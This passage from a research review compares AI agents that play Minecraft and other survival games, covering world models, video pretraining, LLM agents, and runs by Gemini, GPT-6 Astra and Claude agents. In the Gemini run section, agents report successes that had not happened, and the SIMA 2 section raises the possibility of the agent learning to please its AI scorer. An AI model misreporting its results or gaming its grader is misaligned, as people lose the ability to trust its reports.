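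Without the videos, even that much practice would probably have been useless. A policy that started with random weights never learned to collect logs reliably, because breaking a log takes 60 attack actions in a row. An agent with a 50% chance of attacking at each step would do this about once in a billion billion tries.

Baker and colleagues also had to deal with catastrophic forgetting. The pretraining videos showed people smelting iron, but the policy couldn't benefit from this until it had mined ore and built a furnace. While learning to chop wood more reliably, it could lose the later skills before it had a use for them. The researchers therefore penalised the policy for acting too differently from a frozen copy of the pretrained one. Without this penalty, the policy never got past the crafting table.

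### How Dreamer 3 practises in its imagination

Danijar Hafner, who designed Crafter, led the development of DreamerV3 (also called Dreamer 3), an agent that needs no human play data. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented the agent, which trains three networks together: a world model, an actor and a critic.

The agent plays the game and stores its observations, actions and rewards. The world model learns from this record. It compresses each observation into a short code, then uses the code and a possible action to predict the next code, the reward and whether the game will end.

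The agent then practises inside the world model. Starting from a moment in the agent's record, the actor chooses actions and the world model predicts their results for 16 steps. The critic estimates how much reward would follow those steps. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than the critic estimated. In the game itself, the actor picks each action without looking ahead.

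Sixteen steps last less than a second in Minecraft, so Dreamer never imagines a whole journey to a diamond. It tries to get the largest discounted sum of rewards:

R = r₀ + 0.997 r₁ + 0.997² r₂ + …

The subscripts count the steps from now. A reward one minute (1,200 steps) away counts less than 3% as much as an immediate one, and a diamond twenty minutes away counts for almost nothing. Dreamer therefore relied on rewards for 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond, which gave it nearer goals.

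In each of the ten training runs, the agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. Each run took nine days on a single graphics processor. By the end, the agent found a diamond in only 0.4% of its games. Three other learning algorithms that Hafner and colleagues tested never found one.

Dreamer 3 also had an easier version of the game than Video PreTraining. It received a list of its inventory, crafted each item with a single command instead of dragging materials around a menu, and broke blocks faster. Faster breaking removes much of the difficulty that made OpenAI's policy with random weights fail, so the two results don't show that a world model can replace 70,000 hours of video.

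### Dreamer 4 and Mirror

Practising in the real environment isn't always possible, since a partly trained robot can break things. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, therefore trained Dreamer 4 to find diamonds using only 2,541 hours of the contractors' recordings, with no practice in the game itself. It used the ordinary screen, mouse and keyboard.

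Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the video from the players' actions. It then learned to imitate the players on 20 smaller tasks and to predict when they would be rewarded. Finally, it practised those tasks by reinforcement learning inside its world model. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of 1,000 one-hour games and an iron one in 29%, and it found diamonds in 0.7%. This practice inside the world model helped most with the hardest items.

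Dreamer 4 used about 28 times less data than OpenAI's Video PreTraining, which trained on 70,000 hours of web video. Hafner and colleagues put the ratio at 100 because they also count the video that OpenAI found but did not keep. Dreamer 4 did far better than the version of OpenAI's agent that had only imitated people, which rarely made anything more advanced than sticks.

The world model is good enough for a person to play inside it. A player completed 14 of 16 tasks this way, such as building a wall and riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. But the world model's context covers only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the inventory sometimes change by themselves.

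Ryu, Chen and colleagues developed Mirror, the newest of these agents, at MIT (*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, 2026). Its video planner, a large model, generates the next few frames as they would look if a good player were in control. A second network works out which action would produce the first of those frames, and the agent takes that action. The planner then makes a new plan from wherever the agent has ended up.

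The second network does the same job as OpenAI's inverse dynamics model, but it can start with random weights and learn from the agent's own play. If the plan shows a block breaking and the agent turns left instead, the network still gets a correct example of what turning left looks like. An agent that has never broken a block will keep getting the same plan until it breaks one through random variation in its actions. The network can then learn from that success and the agent can go on to the next step, whereas an agent exploring at random would have to complete the whole sequence by chance.

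When Ryu and colleagues trained the second network on the contractors' recorded actions instead, Mirror found diamonds in 5.5% of its games, nearly eight times Dreamer 4's rate, but that was only seven games out of 128. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of Mirror's design, because its planner is a 14-billion-weight model that NVIDIA had already trained, while Dreamer 4 has 2 billion weights and learned only from Minecraft.

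After 140 hours of play with no rewards and no recorded actions, the self-taught version of Mirror made a stone pickaxe in 72.7% of games and an iron one in 15.6%. Dreamer 3 made an iron pickaxe in 1.7% of games after the same amount of play, although its controls were easier. But Mirror's planner had also learned from nearly 3,000 hours of Minecraft video. The self-taught version never mined a diamond.

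Ryu and colleagues think the planner is the bottleneck. To test this, they replaced it with OpenAI's trained agent, which played ahead in a copy of the game, and gave Mirror only the resulting frames. Mirror then found diamonds after about 80 hours of play. This supports their explanation, although the 80 hours don't include the decades of play used to train OpenAI's agent.

### Twenty billion steps of Craftax

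Agents that learn from scratch have also improved without world models. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) describes a policy with just 14 million weights that learned from 20 billion steps of play. It scores 162 points, 71% of the maximum. It makes armour, learns to cast fireballs and fights its way down to the sixth dungeon level, a realm of fire.

The policy uses a standard method that combines proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The best algorithms of 2024 had barely improved between one billion and ten billion steps, so more practice is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

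Cornelisse analyses the game's difficulty in terms of reachability, the chance that an agent unlocks a new achievement by accident. She ran an untrained network through 1,000 games. It often made a wooden pickaxe and entered the dungeon in 0.4% of games, but it never unlocked 53 of the 67 achievements she counts. An agent can reach those only if learning the easy ones first makes the harder ones likely enough to happen by accident.

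At a human player's pace, 20 billion steps would take more than 120 years. Researchers can afford this only because Craftax runs so fast.

A world model can reduce the practice an agent needs. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* reports an agent that earned 69.66% of the maximum reward in Craftax-Classic, Matthews and colleagues' fast version of Crafter, after a million steps, or a little over two days of play. Human players earned 65.0% and Dreamer 3 earned 53.2%. But Craftax-Classic has no dungeons, so the result doesn't show that a world model could make Cornelisse's 20 billion steps unnecessary.

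### SIMA 2

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) combined the two approaches by training an LLM to play from the screen. The team trained Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on recordings of people playing in ten virtual worlds, seven of them commercial games. They mixed in some of Gemini's original training data to preserve its ability to reason and hold a conversation. A larger Gemini model added written reasoning and dialogue to some of the recordings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

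SIMA 2 sees the same picture as a human player and writes text, which software converts into key presses and mouse movements. In the training worlds, it succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1, an earlier agent that wasn't built on an LLM, and came close to human players. Without the extra training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of the tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. Knowing a lot about games was clearly not enough for the models of 2025 to control one. (Newer models can play by keyboard and mouse to some extent, as LiveCraft's results showed.)

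The SIMA Team tested SIMA 2 on two games left out of its training, Minecraft and the Viking village-building game ASKA. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of the 50 categories they tried, while SIMA 1 managed only two, collecting dirt and fighting a spider. People who had played other video games but never Minecraft succeeded about 19% of the time on their first attempts at a sample of the tasks. In ASKA, SIMA 2 could also do more than the most basic tasks.

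This is the best evidence here that an agent's skills can transfer to a new game. SIMA 2 had not played Minecraft before, but Gemini had already learned about the game's creatures and materials. ASKA is a stricter test because it came out in June 2024 and much less had been written about it. Even so, it involves chopping wood, crafting and fighting, which are common in the games SIMA 2 trained on.

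The training damaged some of Gemini's other abilities. SIMA 2 scored 8.4% lower than the original model on a programming test, 15.4% lower on a mathematics test and 19.5% lower on a science test. The SIMA Team call these losses modest, but a drop of nearly a fifth in science seems serious for an agent that is supposed to be general.

### Experience, human data and transfer

The table compares how much the Minecraft agents needed to learn and how often they found diamonds.

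| Agent | Human play | Own practice | Length of game | Games with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video PreTraining | 70,000 hours of web video and 1,962 hours with recorded actions | 194,000 hours | 10 minutes | almost 20% |
| Dreamer 3 | none | 1,400 hours | up to 30 minutes | 0.4% |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours with recorded actions | none | 60 minutes | 0.7% |
| Mirror, with recorded actions | about 3,000 hours | none | 60 minutes | 5.5% |
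| Mirror, self-taught | about 3,000 hours of video only | 140 hours | 60 minutes | none |

The oldest agent has the highest success rate, even though its games were the shortest, because it had by far the most practice. The later agents mainly improved on it by learning from less practice. A person who knows Minecraft takes about 20 minutes to find a diamond, so none of these agents is reliable by human standards.

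Recorded actions may soon matter less than video. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's world model on 2,541 hours of video but gave it the actions for only 100 of those hours. On two measures of image quality, its predictions were nearly as accurate as when it had all the actions. With actions only from the ordinary world, the model could also predict their effects in the Nether and the End, which it had seen only in unlabelled video, with about 80% of the benefit of having all the actions.

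Video still has to show what the agent needs to learn. Ryu and colleagues also trained Mirror on tasks from the BASALT competition, whose goals are hard to score, such as making a beautiful waterfall. They gave the planner videos of people doing each task and let the agent practise for five hours. The agent found a cave in 82% of attempts and made a waterfall in 36%, but it never built an animal pen or a village house. Human players succeeded at least 95% of the time on each of the four tasks.

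Dreamer 3 used the same settings to learn more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and robot control. But it learned each task from scratch, so the trained Minecraft agent can't play Atari. SIMA 2 is a single agent that can play many games, but this required the SIMA Team to collect a large amount of human play.

### Whether language is needed

Dreamer 3 found diamonds without any language, so an agent doesn't need language to get through a long technology tree. But it relied on rewards that people had set for each milestone in order, as Video PreTraining did. Dreamer 4 received a fixed sequence of goals, and Mirror used a hand-written program that chose the next goal from the player's inventory and health. Without that program, Mirror couldn't complete an hour-long task. An LLM can often work out the order of goals from its training text.

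Ryu and colleagues expect models that understand both text and images to take over this planning, because such models are good at abstract plans and bad at fast control, while video planners are the opposite. An LLM would then be one component of a larger system. Mirror's planner already takes short written instructions such as "chop down the tree".

For controlling the game itself, learning from video seems to work better than learning from text. Hafner and colleagues trained an agent based on Gemma 3, a small Google model that understands text and images, on the same recordings as Dreamer 4. The Gemma 3 agent made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games, compared with 29% for Dreamer 4, and never found a diamond. Part of that difference comes from Dreamer 4's practice in imagination. But even when both agents only imitated people, the one that had learned to predict video did better, although Gemma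 3 had trained on far more data. Starting from Gemma 3 still worked better than starting from random weights.

Language seems most useful when an agent has to do many different things. SIMA 2 follows instructions in French and Mandarin, although its play data was all in English. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it worked out that this meant the red one. Gemini's general knowledge probably explains part of SIMA 2's large lead over SIMA 1 in new games, but the comparison doesn't show how much, because SIMA 2 also had more data and a different kind of training.

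Developers also teach agents about a particular game. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) describes a Minecraft agent whose training for mouse-and-keyboard control includes written questions about the game, screenshot captions and questions about what the screenshots show. The paper's reason is that an agent can't reliably turn a task into actions unless it knows the game's creatures, blocks and recipes.

### Whether these agents keep learning

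Like ordinary LLMs, most of these agents are limited because their weights stop changing when training ends. These include Video PreTraining's policy, Dreamer 4 and Cornelisse's policy. Sutton's objection to frozen models therefore applies to them too, even though LeCun would approve of giving Dreamer 4 a world model.

Dreamer 3 comes closer to what Sutton wants, since it updates its weights while it plays and could in principle continue indefinitely. It also replays stored experience, which helps prevent forgetting, but the store holds only five million steps, or about 69 hours of Minecraft. Hafner and colleagues didn't test whether it could learn one game after another without forgetting the first.

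Mirror can also adapt a little without changing its weights, through in-context learning from video instead of text. Ryu and colleagues placed it in the middle of a lava lake that it had to escape. It escaped only 3% of the time when they erased its history after each death, but more often when the frames from earlier attempts remained in its input. With those frames, its path also began to favour particular directions. OpenAI's imitation policy got no comparable benefit from keeping its history.

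In the most direct test of learning after the main training, the SIMA Team let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA without human demonstrations. One Gemini model suggested tasks, another watched the attempts and scored them from 0 to 100, and the team trained the agent on the results. At first, SIMA 2 passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds, it passed them all, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players.

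The same kind of Gemini model scored both the practice and the results, so some of SIMA 2's improvement may come from learning to do what that model scores highly. But in a separate test, where people guided the agent through ASKA's technology tree, the practised version got much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour. In another experiment, practice in artificial city scenes improved its performance on most tasks in natural landscapes.

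This shows that developers can keep training an LLM-based agent on its own experience, and that some of what it learns carries over. It doesn't show that the agent can keep learning this way for years, or that it can do so without losing more of its other abilities. The agent also learns much more slowly than a person. The beginners the SIMA Team recruited learned how the game worked within two or three tasks, so the team could use only their first attempts. SIMA 2 needed repeated rounds of practice and training to get used to ASKA's crafting menu.

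## Playing Minecraft through code and through a screen

An agent that plays through a programming library crafts an item by calling a function, so it never has to use a crafting menu like ASKA's. The interface therefore determines which parts of a game an agent has to master.

Two runs in 2026 show how much the choice between code and screen can matter. In September, GPT-6 Astra played for days by looking at the screen and lost its most valuable items long before it reached the dragon. In October, four Gemini 4 Argon agents killed the dragon by writing programs. Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind Video PreTraining, had called the dragon an even bigger target for AI than diamonds, according to Scientific American.

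### How the Gemini agents played

Faldor and colleagues connected each agent to the game through Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library for writing Minecraft bots. With Mineflayer, a program can read the player's position, health and inventory, detect nearby blocks and creatures, and make the player perform basic actions such as digging up a block or attacking. A plugin plans routes and walks the player along them. The library does not specify what to do or in what order.

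The agent sent each program to the game server with a time limit, normally 60 seconds. It then read what the program had printed and any new chat messages from its teammates before writing the next program.

Half of the programs ran for less than 33.5 seconds. Each player had a program running only about 40% of the time, because the agent spent the rest reading results, thinking and writing. The game kept running meanwhile. The run covered about 81 Minecraft days of twenty minutes each, which add up to its full length of 27 hours. For more than half of the run, each player mostly stood where its last program had left it, which probably explains some of the team's 605 deaths.

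An agent that plays this way also gets information about the game only from what its programs print. One agent wrote a program that announced success without checking that the action had worked. The action had failed, and the agent corrected the message two minutes later. Another agent's player burned to death, and one second later the agent reported that it was coming back with twelve blaze powder. A teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

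### Instructions and shared memory

The agents received one paragraph of instructions about the game. It set the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, allowed any means within the rules of survival mode, and left the agents to divide the work. Their other instructions, which were the same for any environment, were to check the result of each action, try new tools on short tasks first, record lessons so that no agent met the same obstacle twice, and report honestly.

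Each agent had a private memory, access to a shared team memory, and the tools it uses for software work, including web search. None of the programs made a network request, and the chat contains no mention of a web source. This is good evidence that the agents didn't look up a strategy during the run, although a search from an agent's own workspace might not have shown up in the programs or the chat.

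The shared memory was useful early on. Nineteen minutes into the run, an agent called gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting function and explained how to avoid it. A helper function with the fix later appeared in 655 programs, written by all four agents.

Programs that ran out of time caused a more serious problem, because their code could keep running in the background and interfere with the next program. The agents wrote a counter that made this leftover code stop itself, and 1,519 of their 2,783 programs referred to it. By the end they had written 42 helper functions that stayed available between programs, in effect a small skill library, though no one had asked for one by name.

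These are clear examples of learning within a run. Gemini may well have learned about Mineflayer's quirks in training, but the agents didn't avoid them until one had trouble with them and told the rest.

A fifth, non-playing agent, the Observer, checked the players' claims against the server's records and looked for cheating. Neither the Observer nor the researchers, who reviewed a sample of the logs, found any.

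### Finding the stronghold

The team progressed quickly at first. Within ten minutes, an agent called janesick proposed a division of labour, and another, auratian, replied with a different one. They lit a portal to the Nether after 1 hour 42 minutes, with lava that auratian found in a village, and got their first blaze rods after 4 hours 17 minutes.

Three of the agents collected ender pearls by building low shelters, luring Endermen to the shelters and killing them from inside. An Enderman teleports towards a player who looks at it, but it is nearly three blocks tall and can't fit under a two-block ceiling. The agents had 15 pearls after five and a half hours.

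Getting the blaze powder home was harder. A player died in a fire while carrying twelve portions, and a fireball from a Ghast, a floating monster, destroyed another pile of items on the ground. The team didn't have its eyes of ender until 10 hours 43 minutes into the run.

A thrown eye flies only a short way towards the stronghold, so one throw gives a direction and not a distance. Players commonly throw a second eye from somewhere else and find the point where the two lines cross. Janesick did this with a program that recorded the eye's position every 50 milliseconds. On the map, the first throw gave this line:

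(x, z) = (17.5, −164.5) + t × (0.3237, −0.9461)

The first pair of numbers is the starting point, in metres, and the second is the direction of flight. The unknown *t* is the distance along the line. The second throw gave another line with its own unknown distance. At the crossing, the two lines have the same x and the same z, which makes two equations for two unknowns. The program first checked that the lines weren't parallel and then solved the equations. For the first line, *t* came to about 1,280 metres:

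- x = 17.5 + 1,280 × 0.3237 ≈ 432
- z = −164.5 − 1,280 × 0.9461 ≈ −1,376

The portal room was 43 metres away, at (463, −1,406), but the calculation was probably more accurate than that distance suggests. Minecraft divides its world into squares of 16 by 16 blocks, and eyes of ender fly towards the corner of the square where the stronghold begins, not towards the portal room. The calculated coordinates, 432 and −1,376, are both exact multiples of 16, so Janesick seems to have found the corner itself.

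The agent had learned the stronghold's location, which no guide could have told it because the location was unique to that world. But the method for finding it was almost certainly in Gemini's training data. The interface also helped a great deal, since the program could read the eye's position to a ten-thousandth of a metre. A player at a screen has to judge the angle from the picture, and an error of one degree over that distance moves the line 22 metres to the side.

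On the way, Auratian drowned while carrying all twelve eyes, and the team had five minutes to recover them before they vanished. Auratian and janesick each sent the fourth agent, bulicame, the exact location and the deadline. Bulicame picked up all twelve with two and a half minutes left, and reported the portal lit at 13 hours 17 minutes.

### The healing crystals

The agents entered the End a quarter of an hour later and spent the second half of the run there. The dragon killed them repeatedly, and sometimes it got stuck. Leaving the End empty resets a stuck dragon, so at one point all four players jumped into the void within six minutes and respawned at their beds in the ordinary world.

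About 21 hours into the run, auratian told the others that the crystals on top of the ten pillars were restoring the dragon to full health. It also worked out that a player without a pickaxe could climb beside a pillar by stacking dirt, punch the crystal, and dig back down by hand. The team had destroyed all ten crystals by 26 hours 34 minutes, and the dragon died about forty minutes later. Bulicame, which struck the final blow, had 2.5 of its 20 health points left.

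Any good guide to the fight explains the crystals, so Gemini had almost certainly read about them many times. The agents still fought for some seven hours before one of them explained to the team why the dragon kept recovering. They had the knowledge but applied it only after repeated failures led them to it. The climbing method was a better example of solving a new problem, because it depended on what the players were carrying.

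Both discoveries stayed in the team's notes, and Gemini's weights didn't change. To test how much the notes help, one could give them to a new team in a new world and time its fight with the dragon. If the team went straight for the crystals and won in two hours instead of fourteen, that would be strong evidence of lasting learning. The directions to the stronghold would be useless in the new world, but the helper functions should still work.

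### What the run cost and what it leaves uncertain

Faldor and colleagues estimate that the run cost about $520 at Google's introductory prices, or roughly $5 an hour for each player. At standard prices, the run would have cost $1,040. The four agents made about 24,000 calls to the model and processed 1.35 billion tokens of input, an average of about 56,000 per call. Of this input, 91% came from a cache of text the model had already processed, which is cheaper. The agents wrote only about 16 million tokens. Including the Observer and another day of activity after the win, the whole session cost about $810, or $1,620 at standard prices.

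The paper's most important caveat is that Mineflayer gives an agent information that a person has to look for or can't get at all, such as the dragon's internal state and, as with Voyager's commands, blocks behind solid rock. The pathfinding plugin also plans routes that a person plans by eye. Faldor and colleagues say that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse "remains much harder".

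The agents played on Easy, where monsters do less damage than on Normal or Hard and a player can't starve to death. They already knew a lot about Minecraft and Mineflayer, so the run tested whether they could use that knowledge to write working programs and cooperate for more than a day, not whether they could play a game they had never seen.

They were also unreliable. Each player died about every eleven minutes on average, mostly because of monsters, and 22% of the programs ended in an error. The four players each played for about 27 hours, or 109 hours in total, which is more than twice the median time one person takes to finish the game. The server restarted six times, interrupting play for about 20 minutes in total. It saved the world every five minutes and returned to the latest save after a failure, so a restart can't have undone much.

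Finally, this was a single run, the first that Faldor and colleagues launched, so they didn't pick the best of many attempts. But a set-up that succeeds only one time in three will still succeed on its first launch a third of the time. The result shows that such a team can beat Minecraft, but it is very weak evidence of how often it would.

### Two earlier dragon kills

AI agents had killed the dragon before the Gemini team did. Faldor and colleagues describe two earlier reports by independent developers. In Mine AI MCP, a project by the developer AI Bengineering, a single Claude Opus 5 agent killed the dragon on 15 September. It played on Normal, a harder setting than Easy, but it had 37 high-level Minecraft tools. These gave it ready-made commands for actions that the Gemini agents had to program themselves.

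The other project, by a developer named Malde, combined a planner with a second model that chose actions. It played on Peaceful difficulty, where the dragon is almost the only hostile monster, and on a fixed map that speedrunners use.

Faldor and colleagues therefore describe their run as the first, to their knowledge, to complete the game using only the standard library, without a map chosen in advance or game-specific tools written by people. That description seems fair, but each of the three runs was easier than the others in some way. The Claude agent arguably faced the hardest fight but had the most help with its controls.

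### GPT-6 Astra's run for Vals AI

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-6 Astra through ordinary computer use, which means operating a program by looking at its screen and using the keyboard and mouse. OpenAI calls Astra "the world's best computer use model", citing tasks such as filling out online forms and updating customer records. Unlike an online form, Minecraft keeps changing while the model decides what to do, so a monster such as a creeper can move closer in the meantime.

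The most likely length of the run is 141 hours, the figure given by both Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* and IT之家's *Vals AI评测GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Chinese report that also says Vals AI streamed the run on Twitch. Zazoom's *GPT-6 Astra gioca a Minecraft per 121 ore ma perde tutto* (2026) gives 121 hours, and PCGURU's *Ráeresztették a GPT-6 Astrát a Minecraftra* (2026) gives 21. The 21-hour figure can't be right if, as IT之家 reports, Astra spent more than a hundred hours gathering the items it lost. Zazoom's article is the latest of the four, so its figure can't be a count taken while the run was still in progress.

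In a post that PCGURU reproduces, Vals AI wrote that Astra built a semi-automatic blaze farm, a structure for killing blazes as they appear, and collected six blaze rods. Astra then found a warped forest in the Nether, killed at least six Endermen and took three pearls.

Each rod makes two portions of powder, so six rods were enough for all twelve eyes of ender, but there were only enough pearls for three. At one pearl for every two Endermen killed, Astra needed to kill about 18 more Endermen. The Gemini team had reached this stage within five and a half hours, a combined 22 hours of play for its four players.

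Vals AI said on 15 September that Astra had gone further in Minecraft than any previous AI system. The Claude Opus 5 agent's dragon kill is dated the same day, so the claim can be true only if it is limited to agents with an interface comparable to Astra's.

Astra stored its valuable items in a chest next to its bed at camp, and a creeper blew up both. Astra only found out later that everything was gone. Tom's Hardware quotes Vals AI as saying, "It all went downhill from here." A player without a bed returns to the world's starting point after dying. Tom's Hardware exaggerates when it says that losing the bed effectively reset the agent's progress to zero, because an explosion at the camp wouldn't have destroyed a distant blaze farm or any notes the agent had made on how to find it.

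### The potato farm

After the loss, Astra spent several hours farming potatoes. IT之家 reports that it repeatedly generated reminders to carry important items and never leave them in an unprotected chest. It also became cautious around green objects and mistook sugar cane for a creeper. At one point it generated a reminder that the tall green thing ahead was sugar cane. Viewers urged it to continue the adventure, but it kept farming.

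Headlines called the agent defeated or depressed, and IT之家 wrote about post-traumatic paranoia. These words describe how the behaviour looked to people but don't explain it. The Chinese report doesn't establish the cause.

A more mundane explanation fits at least as well. A model's next action depends on its input, and Astra's input by then seems to have included its own repeated warnings about danger and loss, which would make cautious actions more likely. Farming is also a low-risk way to get food, which a player who has lost everything needs, so the first hour of it may even have been sensible.

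This is also a guess, and one run can't confirm it. Researchers could test it by starting many runs from a save made just after the explosion and removing the warnings from the agent's input in half of them. If the agents without warnings went back to the Nether sooner, the warnings probably kept the original agent away.

Mineflayer would have labelled the sugar cane and any creeper correctly and given their exact positions, whereas an agent playing through a screen has to tell one green shape from another. But the Gemini team's deaths show that knowing where the monsters are isn't enough to keep an agent safe.

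### How much of the difference comes from the interface

The two runs aren't enough to answer this because they used different models and the Gemini agents had backup that Astra lacked. The Gemini agents had three teammates who could pick up what a dead player dropped, and if one of them lost a chest, the others still had whatever they were carrying.

Comparisons that keep the model the same are more informative. In EviCraft, the same models reached a diamond far less often once their commands could no longer detect ore hidden behind rock.

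The software that manages a model's memory can matter as much. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the benchmark's default harness and 99.9% with one from OpenAI that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with prior work available to it, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Those games are turn-based, so the agent never has to react in real time.

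Playing through a screen is difficult largely because of time pressure. The technology site tbreak reports that Astra also finished the puzzle game Portal, working from screenshots and the player's coordinates. The game paused whenever the model was processing an image or choosing an action, and only about two of the experiment's almost 24 hours were active play. If the game had kept running, the player would have stood still for the rest of that time. Standing still that long is usually fatal during a Minecraft night, though it is harmless in an empty Portal test chamber. LiveCraft doesn't pause for agents, which probably helps explain their low scores there.

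General-purpose controls hindered earlier models even more. Binksmith's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* describes an experiment in which seven agents, one of them running GPT-5, each had a Linux computer and a week to complete as many games as possible. They won none, which Binksmith contrasts with Claude's attempts at Pokémon, where the model had game-specific help such as a pathfinding tool.

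Playing Minecraft through code tests different abilities from playing it through a screen, and it isn't simply easier. Most people who can beat the game couldn't write a program that measures the flight of an eye of ender and solves for the crossing point. A result is hard to interpret without knowing which abilities the software supplied.

| Interface | What it supplies | What it leaves to the agent |
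|---|---|---|
| High-level game tools (the Claude Opus 5 agent) | Ready-made commands for playing Minecraft | Choosing and ordering the commands, and recovering from failures |
| Mineflayer with pathfinding (Faldor and colleagues) | Exact names and positions of blocks and creatures, even behind rock; routes; basic actions | The plan, the programs and their repair, while the game keeps running |
| Commands limited to what the agent has seen or touched (EviCraft) | Exact names of visible blocks in every direction; a game that pauses | The plan and the search for hidden resources |
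| Screenshots with coordinates (Portal, as tbreak reports) | The player's exact position; a game that pauses | Interpreting the picture and solving the puzzles |
| Screen, keyboard and mouse (the Vals AI run and LiveCraft) | The picture that a human player sees | Recognising objects, finding the way, aiming and using menus, as well as the plan; in LiveCraft, also reacting in time |

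## Where long survival runs stall

The Vals AI and Gemini runs differed in too many ways to show which abilities tend to fail first. Better evidence comes from studies that give every model the same controls, or that change only one part of an agent.

### Fourteen models in one world

In *ASIWorld*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) put fourteen models into a shared online survival game for seven hours. The researchers, most of whom work at Tencent's Lightspeed Studios, built the game for AI agents. Each model controlled one character, which had to eat and rest, gather materials, make equipment, build a house and fight through dungeons.

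Every model ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding harness, with the same instructions and tools. The agents could read the game's public guide but couldn't search the web, and they started without ready-made scripts. They could send single commands or write programs that kept running while the model planned its next step.

The researchers scored the agents from the server's records, not from what the agents reported. Each agent got a score out of 100 in four domains, in which late achievements count up to three times as much as early ones. The overall score is a weighted average:

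overall = 0.35 × combat + 0.30 × crafting + 0.20 × survival + 0.15 × building

Lin and colleagues also checked six capabilities within each domain: understanding the world, planning, execution, self-management, learning from errors and social interaction. In the combat domain, for example, leaving a dungeon alive counts as self-management, and in the survival domain, recovering from starvation counts as learning from errors.

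| Model | Survival | Combat | Building | Crafting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.9 | 31.4 | 0.0 | 85.2 | 48.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.6 | 3.9 | 100.0 | 63.7 | 47.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 59.6 | 23.7 | 72.7 | 49.7 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.3 | 2.8 | 100.0 | 69.4 | 44.9 |
| Muse Wonder | 60.6 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 52.9 | 44.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9 | 8.5 | 72.7 | 42.9 | 38.9 |
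| Gemini 3.8 Flash (last) | 16.4 | 0.0 | 28.8 | 36.3 | 18.5 |

The other seven models scored between 21.7 and 31.4. Claude Opus 5.5 built nothing but still came first, because building counts for so little of the score. If the four domains counted equally, Claude Opus 5 would lead and Claude Opus 5.5 would come sixth.

An agent can get a survival score of about 60 without nearly dying. It gets 60.9 if it hasn't run out of food or energy at any regular check and completes the farming cycle, but tries only three of the eleven foods and cooks only one of the five meals. Eleven of the fourteen agents avoided running out of food or energy at least 85% of the time.

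The agents stalled on later tasks. Nine started a house, and five placed all 37 pieces. Only four got beyond the first floor of a dungeon, and only Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 defeated a boss. Early progress was a poor predictor of later success. DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 completed nearly all the tutorials and soon made basic tools, but none finished a house or beat a boss.

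### Steps that nothing prompts

The agents usually recovered when the game returned an error or their character began to starve. All those that ran out of food found some, and all those that chose an invalid building site eventually chose a valid one. All but one of the agents that lacked materials for an item or lost a fight later crafted something or won.

These checks don't count how many tries an agent needed. MiMo V2.6 Pro picked an invalid building site 468 times and a valid one seven times. Stronger models tended to change their scripts after a rejection, while weaker ones often repeated a command until it worked.

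The agents were much worse at steps that no error message prompted them to take. A door lock takes two pieces of wood and one of stone, and its instructions are on the same page of the guide as those for the house. The house takes hundreds of trips to gather materials, and the game counts the pieces as the player adds them. After the counter reached 37 out of 37, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder fitted a lock, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moved on to other things without fitting one.

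The lock is worth about four points of the overall score. With it, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would have scored 50.1 and come first.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the counter kept the agents focused on the 37 pieces, and the agents had forgotten the lock by the time they finished. But the agents may have decided that the house didn't need a lock. Similarly, an agent with plenty to eat has little reason to learn five recipes. Empty equipment slots are harder to explain as a sensible choice. Twelve agents filled at most two of their five slots, and most of them got no further than the second floor of a dungeon. Claude Opus 5.5 filled all five and reached the fifth floor.

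Asking a model directly about a detail can show whether it has forgotten the detail or failed to act on it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *TriggerBench*, using ordinary conversations. In one example, a cello is in the boot of a taxi and, many messages later, the user writes that they have arrived. A good assistant should mention the cello. GPT-4o correctly answered at least 98% of direct questions about such details, even with 100,000 tokens of conversation in its input. But as the conversations got longer, the share of cases where it raised the problem unasked fell from over 90% to under 40%.

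On tasks about keeping track of things like the cello, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 57% to 100% when the user had already made a general request for a reminder.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models. The newer GPT-5.2, with high reasoning effort, gave 98% of the reminders in conversations of normal length, but it also gave a needless reminder in more than half of the cases where the user had already dealt with the problem. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested agents that had to remember errands during a simulated week. The best agent, using GPT-5.4, got an F1 score of only 65.1%.

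A survival agent could probably get the same benefit by turning the guide into a checklist, with the lock as one item, before it starts to build.

### Bursts of progress and solitary play

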